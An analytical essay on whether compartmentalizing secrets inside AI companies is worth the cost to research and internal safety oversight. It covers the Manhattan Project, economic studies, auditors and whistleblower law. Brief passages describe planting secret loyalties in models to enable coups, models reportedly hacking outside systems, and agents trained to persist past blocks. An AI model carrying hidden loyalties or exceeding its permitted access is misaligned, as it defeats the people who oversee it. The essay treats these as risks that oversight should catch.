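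J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a weekly colloquium at which staff discussed technical problems from across the project. Groves complained that they talked too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings raised morale, and the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, according to a history from the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Groves also restricted what Los Alamos could discuss with the other sites. He ruled out engineering details at the Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge, which produced enriched uranium. He also ruled out production schedules, which Los Alamos needed.

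So compartmentalization remained between Los Alamos and the other sites, and between the laboratory's scientists and its technicians. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described an incident at each of these boundaries.

### A near miss at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge was learning to separate uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the more common uranium-238. Its staff could not measure the proportion of uranium-235 correctly, even though Los Alamos kept sending them written instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go and watch them work. According to Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*, the Army first refused because its policy was to keep all the information about Los Alamos in one place.

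When Segrè finally got there, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. They told him they planned to handle the purified material in the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium to be dangerous. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium atoms, so a dangerous reaction in water needs far less uranium, perhaps a hundredth as much by Feynman's account. Such a reaction would not have destroyed a city, but the radiation could have killed people nearby.

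Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the Oak Ridge plant. Feynman found boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall, where Segrè had noticed only the boxes on one side. An officer asked Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them, and a colonel agreed after five minutes. The engineers then did their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

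This is good evidence that compartmentalization can hide a dangerous error from everyone who could recognize it, although it is a single story that a famous storyteller told decades later. The Army fixed the problem without abandoning compartmentalization, by sending two visitors and letting some engineers learn facts that were elementary at Los Alamos.

### Did knowing the purpose make Feynman's group faster?

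Los Alamos used IBM punch-card machines to calculate what would happen inside the bomb. The machines added and multiplied numbers that operators fed in. Many of the operators were young soldiers with technical training, and nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

When Feynman took over the group, it had completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the work to the operators. According to Feynman, they were thrilled, began to work at night without supervision and invented better methods. They then completed nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate.

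Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, compared this account with other records. He gives a speed of less than one problem a month beforehand, and 12 problems from April to July 1945. That is still more than a threefold improvement, but much of it has other possible explanations:

- The group began to run up to three problems at once, with different coloured cards for each, so that fewer machines stood idle. Archer considers this a major part of the gain.
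- New IBM machines, in use from November 1944, could multiply three numbers together, and some could also divide.
- Feynman had replaced Stanley Frankel, who had become so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone.
- None of the operators had used punch-card machines before they joined, so they were still gaining experience.
- The first test of the bomb was approaching, and the scientists wanted answers within weeks.

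The group also finished nothing in March 1945, so a comparison that starts in April looks especially good.

Some evidence does favour Feynman's explanation. He took over in January, but the improvement came only after the talk, which Archer thinks was probably in April. Archer also credits the operators with finding ways to work more efficiently, so the coloured cards may have been partly a result of the talk. But no similar group went without the talk, so nobody can separate its effect from that of everything else that changed.

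Telling the operators also put little secret information at risk. Archer lists about 20 of them, and they needed to learn what their numbers were for but not how to build the bomb. An AI company could likewise tell engineers who prepare data or maintain software for a restricted project what their work is for.

Secrecy also kept IBM from sending anyone to assemble the machines, because the company didn't know where they were going. Feynman and two colleagues started assembling them, and John Johnston, an IBM repairman whom the Army had drafted, arrived three days after the machines. The next month Johnston suggested a faster multiplier based on a prototype he had seen at IBM. He could suggest it because he knew about both IBM's research and the laboratory's problem.

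### Fuchs and Hall

The open side of Los Alamos also had two of the most damaging spies of the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team in 1944, worked on the theory of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction begins. Theodore Hall, who was 18 when he arrived from Harvard, worked on implosion experiments.

Each gave Soviet intelligence information about the plutonium bomb without knowing about the other, so the Soviets could compare the two accounts. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviets a year or two.

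Fuchs confessed in 1950 and served nine years in a British prison. American codebreakers found evidence against Hall in Soviet messages, but using it in court would have revealed that the United States could read those messages, and the government never charged him.

Stricter compartments would probably have limited what both men knew about the rest of the bomb, but they would still have known about implosion because it was their job. Fuchs had also worked in New York on a method for separating uranium before he moved to Los Alamos. He told the Soviets about that too, so part of what he gave away came from his transfer between compartments rather than from the colloquium.

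The closed parts of the project leaked as well. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, passed on rough sketches of equipment for the implosion bomb, even though the compromise over the colloquium shut out technicians like him. George Koval, a Soviet agent, checked for radiation at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, a job that took him into many buildings. His safety work made him an integrator, and a company that appoints people to inspect all its compartments takes the same risk.

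As far as anyone knows, scientists at Los Alamos gave away more about the bomb's design than people at the compartmentalized sites did. But they also knew more about it, and they had to make the bomb work. The Manhattan Project is therefore evidence that sharing information freely within a secured site can produce results quickly and can also make a spy more valuable, but it gives no reliable measure of either effect.

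### Patents that the government kept secret

Economists have found better comparisons, including the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. The orders covered more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in every 25. An inventor who received one could not disclose the invention or obtain a patent, and could be fined or imprisoned for violating the order. Nearly all the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945.

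In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used that common end date to study how secrecy affected later inventions. An application from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one from 1945 stayed hidden for less than a year. If secrecy holds back research, later inventors should make less use of inventions that stayed hidden longer.

Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones over 1.5 times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. So Gross looked at how the gap between secret and open patents changed as the period of secrecy got shorter:

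- effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open, for 1945 applications) − (secret − open, for 1940 applications)

He identified 6,353 secret applications that eventually became patents. Among those from firms and inventors without wartime government research contracts, applications filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those filed in 1940 to receive at least one later citation, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference was clearest in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy mostly delayed later work.

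Secrecy had no detectable effect on how often government research contractors' inventions were cited. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with people they vouched for, such as military suppliers. If those permissions explain the result, a good system for granting access might prevent much of the harm that secrecy does to research. But contractors also had the government as a customer, which could explain the result too, and Gross did not test the effect of the permissions separately.

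The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New technical words from the titles of secret patents remained rare in other patents and in books until 1945, when their use jumped. We can't learn much about spying from this, since the information Fuchs gave the Soviet Union didn't appear in books either.

Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved away from the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. This finding probably applies less well to an AI company, because those firms had lost the chance to profit from their inventions, while a researcher whose project becomes restricted still gets paid.

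### Science cut off by the First World War

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied a longer separation. The First World War divided scientists in Germany and its allies from those in Britain, France and later the United States. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organizers cancelled international conferences or invited scientists from only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

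Iaria and his co-authors studied papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. They found that the share of citations to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 percent, but citations to that camp's prewar research did not fall in the same way. This suggests that scientists didn't know about the new work, since a political refusal to cite the enemy would have affected older papers too.

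They then compared fields that had relied on research from the other camp with fields that had relied on research at home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on leading work from enemy countries, unlike American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. To check whether war work or deaths caused the difference, the economists left out chemists, who did the most weapons research, and adjusted for how hard the war hit different countries. The result held, and scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die at a higher rate than others.

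The losses depended on the quality of the missing research. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. More productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as less productive ones, though they had more to lose. This is discouraging for an AI company, because the ideas it most wants to restrict are probably the ones its best researchers could use most productively.

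The two camps' paper titles also became less similar. In a company, that could mean that teams stop learning from each other or that they try a wider range of approaches.

### Genes and mice

Two studies of biology looked at milder restrictions. When the company Celera sequenced a gene before the public Human Genome Project, it held intellectual property rights over that gene until the project sequenced it too, which took up to two years. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that these rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

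*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) examined what happened when academics gained easier access to patented methods for engineering mice. The chemical company DuPont held the patents. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made the methods much cheaper for academics to use, according to the American Economic Association. New researchers then entered the field, and scientists explored a wider range of ideas.

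That result suggests a weakness in the need-to-know rule. A manager drawing up an access list can usually name the people already working on a problem, but will find it much harder to name someone from another field who would have an unexpected use for the information.

| Study | What it found | Why a company's walls might cost less | Why they might cost more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Longer secrecy made later citation less likely, except for government contractors | Managers can let chosen colleagues in, and staff lose no property rights | Other inventors could still build on most patents, while a compartment may hold the company's main project |
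| Iaria and colleagues | About 30 percent less output from US biochemists than from biologists | Staff can still read all published research | Nothing published may be as good as the company's own unpublished ideas |
| Williams | 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development | Colleagues don't need to negotiate legal rights | Outsiders knew the genes existed, but staff may not know that a project does |
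| Murray and colleagues | Easier access brought in new researchers and more varied work | Managers can move people between projects | Access lists favour people whose need is already obvious |

These studies measure different things, so averaging their percentages would not produce an estimate for an AI company. Together, though, the studies show that restricting useful knowledge reduces or delays other people's work. The null result for government contractors gives some reason to think that a company could limit these losses and delays by answering requests quickly and approving those that meet a real need.

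### Paying for guards, locks and background checks

The US government's Information Security Oversight Office estimated that agencies spent about $18.4 billion on the classification system in the 2017 financial year, or roughly $6,300 for each of the nearly three million people with access. The estimate includes guards, secure computers, background checks and training, but not the work that the rules prevented.

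At the same rate, a company with 1,000 researchers would spend about $6.3 million a year, far less than the reported cost of training GPT-4. Separate isolated buildings would cost much more, because the government average includes many people who rarely handle classified material. Even so, the lost research time would probably be a greater burden on a leading AI developer than the price of the equipment.

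Background checks can take a long time. In 2004 Congress set a goal of completing 90 percent of clearance decisions within an average of 60 days. By 2018 the backlog had reached about 725,000 investigations, and many applicants for Top Secret clearances waited more than a year. The government has since cut the backlog sharply.

In AI, a new employee's special knowledge could be out of date after a year's wait to start work. Companies can avoid the wait at most security levels by running shorter checks of their own. The delay becomes a serious problem at ISL5, where the most sensitive insights require government clearance or an equivalent.

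Governments also tend to keep more secrets than they need. In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the United States classified too much information and kept it secret for too long. It described secrecy as a form of regulation that officials could impose without properly weighing the burden on everyone else. The commission thought keeping fewer secrets would help protect the important ones, because people lose respect for a system that also covers trivial information. It recommended a law requiring officials to weigh the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks, and a normal limit of ten years on classification.

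The commission was judging government, and it did not estimate the amount of research that secrecy had prevented. But a company can easily make the same mistake, because its managers face the lopsided incentives that the 9/11 Commission found in government. Setting an expiry date for each compartment would help, and compartments for AI insights should usually expire much sooner than ten years.

### Evidence from AI developers

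No AI developer appears to have published a comparison of its research before and after introducing compartments. The available evidence comes from a few unnamed OpenAI employees and the 20 experts in RAND's study.

McKay reports that some OpenAI staff found the early, all-or-nothing tents almost impossible to work with. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Both articles draw on the same Financial Times report, so neither independently confirms the other, and neither gives the number of people who complained or the amount of time they lost.

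The complaints were partly about where OpenAI had drawn the boundaries. When access is all or nothing, a colleague who needs one result must either go without it, which slows research, or join the whole project, which adds another person who could leak it. OpenAI's later move to partial access may have improved both speed and security.

OpenAI finished its o1 model inside a tent and released it in 2024, which shows that a company can complete an important project under such rules. But the rules could still have held back a lot of research, much of it by people outside the tent, who might have improved o1 or used its methods in their own work.

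The experts in RAND's study disagreed strongly about measures that would reduce productivity, collaboration or the quality of a company's culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and those who worried about the expense generally accepted that the security was needed. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular company. The study did not quantify that expense.

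Experts also disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered it essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to rise unevenly. ISL1 and ISL2 should disrupt work very little, because they mostly consist of good practice that many leading developers may already follow. Staff would begin to notice the constraints at ISL3, but the company would still look much like an ordinary one. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how a company operates. ISL5 allows no exceptions, even when a system has failed and the people who could fix it are in the wrong compartment.

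The tension between security and research is likely to be worse for insights than for weights. A company can protect a weights file mainly by restricting access to a few systems, but protecting an idea means restricting conversations, documents and travel.

Strict rules could also shrink the pool of recruits. City AM notes that many of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent, and that security has tightened amid growing concern about xenophobia in sensitive jobs. A company that treats nationality or ancestry as a warning sign could lose good researchers who pose no threat. Evidence from the First World War suggests that losing contact with the best researchers would be particularly damaging.

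Anthropic may eventually have better figures from its prototypes of isolated environments. It could measure how much work slows down fairly directly, for example by recording how long experiments take and how often people wait for access. It would be much harder to count the ideas people might have had if they had talked to each other.

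## Does secrecy inside a company make safety problems harder to see?

A researcher who can't see into a compartment can't offer ideas to the project inside it or notice when something there goes wrong. At Oak Ridge, nobody recognized the danger from the uranium until a physicist from Los Alamos visited.

An AI developer that hides a project from most of its staff may also hide it from its safety researchers. Those researchers might not learn that a model is training on a new kind of task, or that a team has switched off a monitoring tool to save computing time. Outside assessors could miss these changes too, if they see only what managers and safety staff know to show them.

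### Fewer thieves, fewer witnesses

The formula for the chance of a leak also works for warnings. If n people can see a project, and each has an independent chance q of noticing a hidden problem and reporting it:

- chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 2 percent, a number chosen only for illustration, and each person again has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a year.

| Who can see the project | At least one leak in a year | At least one report of the problem |
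|---|---|---|
| 200 staff | 18% | 98% |
| 50 staff | 4.9% | 64% |
| 10 staff | 1.0% | 18% |
| 10 staff and two auditors | 1.2% | 80% |

Cutting access from 200 people to 10 prevents most leaks, but it also removes most of the chance that anyone reports a safety problem. For the last row, we assume that each auditor has a 50 percent chance of finding and reporting the problem, because looking for problems is an auditor's job.

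The model probably overestimates the chance that someone in a large group will speak up, because people often stay silent together, as they did in Jack Teixeira's unit. It may overestimate that chance even more for small groups. A manager with something to hide can pick ten people who are unlikely to object, so q falls along with n.

Safety reports also achieve nothing if managers ignore them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, staff had already seen the danger, and wider access would not have helped much.

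### A small group with sole access

The most alarming version of the argument concerns leaders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them. Someone could give models secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Senior officials in an AI project or a government could keep exclusive access to systems with superhuman skill at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking.

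Strict compartments could make all three easier. To plant a secret loyalty, someone has to change how a model is trained. In an open company, a colleague might come across the strange training examples or ask why a run used extra data. In a compartment of five people, nobody else would have that chance, and any member who mentioned it outside would be breaking the rules. The compartment's leader could give the plan a codeword and present the secrecy as protection against spies. Once AI systems can do most of the engineering, the leader may not need the other four people, any of whom could have refused.

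Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, more government oversight, and sharing the most capable systems with several stakeholders. This sharing can be compatible with need-to-know, because other groups could use the same model through an interface that returns only answers, without receiving the weights.

The main reply is that junior staff can tamper with a model too. Anyone who can edit the training data could plant a secret loyalty, so reducing the number of people with that access from 500 to 20 removes most of the potential culprits. The ByteDance intern who disrupted a training run shows that junior insiders do sometimes interfere with training. The case for worrying about executives depends more on predictions about what future AI will be able to do.

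Compartments protect a company from its staff but do little to protect it from its leaders, who decide where the boundaries go. A two-person rule for changes to training data would help against leaders only if they could not choose or dismiss the second person.

### Can auditors see everything?

A company could keep its compartments small and give a few auditors access to all of them. The auditors would need to read training data, logs and instructions but not change them, so they would add little risk of tampering. They could also work on the company's own machines and take away only their conclusions.

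But these auditors would be integrators, so each could leak everything. In the earlier model of five compartments, adding two auditors raises the chance of losing every secret in a year from about 0.02 percent to about 0.2 percent. If the company already has 20 integrators, the same two auditors raise that chance only from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. A company that lets 20 of its own staff work across compartments therefore can't plausibly cite security as a reason to refuse two auditors.

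The objection is much stronger at ISL5, where nobody is allowed to belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Each compartment could have its own auditor, but then nobody would see how the projects fit together. Suppose one compartment trains agents to keep trying when something blocks them, and another gives agents open access to the internet. Each auditor might reasonably approve the project they see, even though the combination is dangerous.

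Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include in ISL4 an independent security assessment of each compartment, with exercises in which testers try to break in. The assessors check whether secrets can get out, so a compartment could pass even if it held a dangerous model. A company would have to arrange safety audits separately.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on computing power, staff numbers, test scores and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

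METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes only part of the evidence for its conclusions. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

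The published evidence is ambiguous by itself. A benchmark index of Anthropic's models gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but including all developers' models reduces it to 1.4. The hidden evidence might show which figure is closer to the truth, although METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it.

Access let METR find things that outsiders could not. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup but added that exceeding twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed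 that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The arrangement largely solved the problem of internal secrecy for METR, but left the public to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, because rivals would want to steal details of how a leading company speeds up its research. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping those details secret, and it decided what to remove. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report. That would provide a second check, but it would also let more people see the secrets.

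An auditor that depends on a company for access might also hesitate to criticize it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they assess, but a company could still decline to invite a harsh critic back. METR does not seem to have held back so far. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. Anthropic has since given six METR employees company equipment and office space but can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

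METR can also combine information from different companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could keep each company's information separate by assigning different staff to each one, an arrangement known as a Chinese wall, but this would make the companies harder to compare.

Auditors have to protect their own systems too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. The March incident looks more like theft of computing power than an attempt to steal a developer's secrets.

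### Reporting a danger without leaking it

An engineer who finds a danger inside a compartment may not be allowed to discuss it with anyone outside. Whistleblower law can give her someone to tell, because it protects reports to particular recipients, such as a regulator. Such a report differs from a leak because it goes to one of those recipients.

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects some reports by employees of the companies that develop them. According to the text on FindLaw, it covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists. A developer can't use a contract to prevent a protected report, so the nondisclosure agreements that RAND recommends for each compartment at ISL3 could not lawfully block one.

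The company's monitoring may catch an employee who copies files from several compartments. She could reduce that risk by telling an investigator which documents to request instead of copying them, but the investigator would then need access to those compartments.

Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

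LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear which employees these protections cover. They could cover a large share of the staff or only part of the safety team. This ambiguity could matter a great deal in a small compartment, where the only witness to a problem might be an engineer who prepares data and has no formal safety role.

According to LawAI, SB 53 gives no whistleblower protection to outside evaluators or most contractors. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Outsiders whom a company lets into its compartments to look for safety problems may therefore have less legal protection than its own staff.

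Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who filed a report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. Anonymity works poorly in a compartment of ten people, where the details of a report may reveal who wrote it.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliation, which is far too little to deter a large developer, but the employee can also seek damages.

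Federal protection has more gaps. Federal rules for private employees mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and AI safety warnings often don't fit them (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). As of August 2026, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would have protected AI employees who reported a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it broke no law. A similar amendment to the annual defence bill also covered contractors.

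Contracts can silence former employees too. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

RAND's decision to count whistleblower channels as a security measure at ISL2 makes sense, because an employee who trusts a lawful channel has less reason to give files to a journalist or post them online. The channels also cost little compared with the barriers that RAND adds at higher levels.

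### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
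2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The board committee could be the most useful safeguard against concealment by executives, since auditors could take their findings to directors who don't work for the chief executive. But the committee can't ask about a project it has never heard of. For the checks to work, someone independent of management would need a complete list of compartments, even if that person could not open them all. The list would be a valuable secret, but would reveal much less than the files in the compartments.

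The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it does not rule out later laws. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. A company that kept its auditors out of its most secret project would therefore face no legal penalty under the accord.

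## When is compartmentalization worth its cost?

Compartments slow a company's research every year, whereas the leak they guard against may never happen. The company can compare the slowdown with the potential leak by measuring both in months of lead lost to rivals.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that losing all its secrets would cost a company eight months of its lead, and that losing a fifth of them would cost a fifth as much. Then:

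- months saved per year = 8 × (expected share lost without compartments − expected share lost with them)
- break-even slowdown = months saved ÷ 12

In the earlier model of 1,000 people, five compartments cut the expected share lost in a year from 63 percent to 18 percent, which saves about 3.6 months. Slowing research by 30 percent also loses 3.6 months a year, so the compartments are worth having only if they slow it by less than that.

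If leaks are rarer, the compartments are worth much less. When the open store has only a 5 percent chance of leaking in a year, the same division saves 0.3 months, or about ten days. A slowdown of about 3 percent would cancel that saving.

The table gives the break-even slowdown for other assumptions.

| Yearly chance of a leak from the open store | Full leak costs 2 months | Full leak costs 8 months | Full leak costs 24 months |
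|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 8% | 30% | 90% |
| 20% | 3% | 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 3% | 8% |
| 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The last row uses the rate of known espionage cases among Americans with access to classified information. At that rate, if a full leak loses the company eight months, compartments save it about four hours a year.

Nobody knows the true value of any of the three inputs. The eight months is an assumption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen insights could save an adversary years of work, but a company that is three months ahead of its closest rival can lose at most three months of its lead to that rival. No AI developer has published a measurement of the slowdown, though milder restrictions in other fields cut research by up to about 30 percent.

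Whether compartmentalization is worthwhile depends mostly on the leak rate, because the earlier estimates of the rate for one person differ by a factor of more than 20,000. A company can't learn much about this rate from its own records, since it may not have noticed past thefts. But it could learn something about how much compartmentalization slows work by dividing one project into compartments and timing it.

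The first few compartments matter most. When leaks are rare, two equal compartments prevent half of the expected loss, five prevent 80 percent and ten prevent 90 percent. The company will probably need more integrators as it adds compartments, so the last few may save nothing.

The amount of research lost also depends on which researchers have to work under the restrictions. If 100 of the 1,000 researchers hold most of the valuable secrets, slowing only those 100 by 20 percent reduces the company's total research by 2 percent. The loss is larger if everyone else has to wait for their results.

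Less disruptive measures can reduce what compartments add. In the earlier model, a second approver cuts the open store's expected loss to 9.5 percent, which saves 4.3 months without any compartments. Adding five compartments and 20 integrators after that saves only another 0.6 months, so a 5 percent slowdown would cancel the benefit. This is a good argument for starting with approval when the asset is a file, but it doesn't apply to an idea that an employee can remember and pass on without anyone's approval.

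### What months of lead leave out

Someone who steals a model to write malicious software or plan a biological attack may not care about the company's lead over its rivals. The calculation gives no weight to a model that rivals overtook a year ago, but such a model could still be dangerous.

The models that companies keep for internal use may do the most harm if stolen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that they include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. It also reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. Defenders would therefore have little time to prepare if a model that was good at hacking were stolen.

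The company would bear only part of this harm, so its break-even slowdown is lower than the public's. If the harm to everyone else were as bad as losing eight months' lead, including it would double the break-even slowdown in the 5 percent case to about 5 percent. That gives governments a reason to pay for some of the security or to require it.

The calculation also counts five small losses as equal to one total loss. A company that could not recover from a total loss would accept a larger slowdown, because compartments cut the yearly chance of one from 63 percent to 2 percent, even with 20 integrators.

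Other omissions make compartments look better than they are. Months of lead don't measure the loss of internal oversight or the risk of tampering. But people who think AI is advancing too quickly might count slower research as a benefit, at least if rivals slowed down too.

### Vetting, monitoring, pay and prosecution

Most other measures against insiders try to reduce the number of people who steal or the chance that they succeed.

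| Measure | What it reduces | Where it is weak | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Number of untrustworthy people hired | People who change after they join | Slow hiring and intrusive checks |
| Monitoring | Time before anyone notices a theft | Memory and conversation | Loss of privacy; false alarms |
| Pay and good treatment | Temptation and resentment | Ideology and threats | Expense |
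| Contracts and prosecution | Temptation; a rival's use of stolen files | People whom courts can't reach | Slow, and starts after the loss |
| Compartments | Share that one insider can take | Integrators and administrators | Slower research and weaker oversight |

Vetting mostly slows hiring rather than daily work. If it halved each person's chance of leaking, the open store's yearly risk of a leak would fall from 63 percent to 39 percent, saving about 1.9 months of lead. But a company would struggle to tell whether its checks had that effect. Robert Hanssen, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira had all passed the US government's checks.

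Spies are also rare, so even a good check wrongly flags many honest people. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is a spy, and a check catches 80 percent of spies but also flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 50 honest employees and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy.

Monitoring can continue after someone joins. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it used its own models to examine the hidden recorder and identify who planted it. No court has yet tested that identification. Monitoring works better alongside compartments, because reading another team's files stands out more than it would in an open company. But monitoring may also discourage honest employees from looking into a safety problem if they expect to have to explain every search.

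Generous pay makes bribes less tempting. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, OpenAI let current and former staff sell up to $30 million of shares each in October 2025, and about 600 people sold a total of $6.6 billion. The average of $11 million each is far more than the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a criminal group's whole operation. The most capable states could still offer more, and money may not help an employee whose family is under threat.

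High pay doesn't reliably prevent theft for personal advantage either. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li copied its files around the time he sold about $7 million of its stock. Shares that an employee gets only by staying probably deter theft better than shares already sold, because the employee has more to lose. But a company can misuse that hold over its staff, as OpenAI did when it made Daniel Kokotajlo choose between his equity and his right to criticize it.

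Treating employees well costs less than compartmentalizing their work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how stricter security would affect their work, and offering counselling, ethics advisers and flexible hours to those in stressful safety and security jobs. Nobody has measured how many leaks this would prevent, but disgruntled employees are a recognized risk, and unpopular security rules could create more of them.

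Contracts and the threat of prison work best on people who expect to stay in the country. According to Constantin, prosecutors asked the court to seal the charges against Alfozan because they feared he would flee if he learned of them before his arrest. Linwei Ding's sentence of less than a year may also weaken the deterrent for some would-be thieves.

The government continues to bring cases, and in February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers in San Jose for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. In *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the US Department of Justice alleges that some of the data went to Iran. The charges are unproven. Courts can at least stop a domestic rival from using stolen data.

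### Screening by nationality

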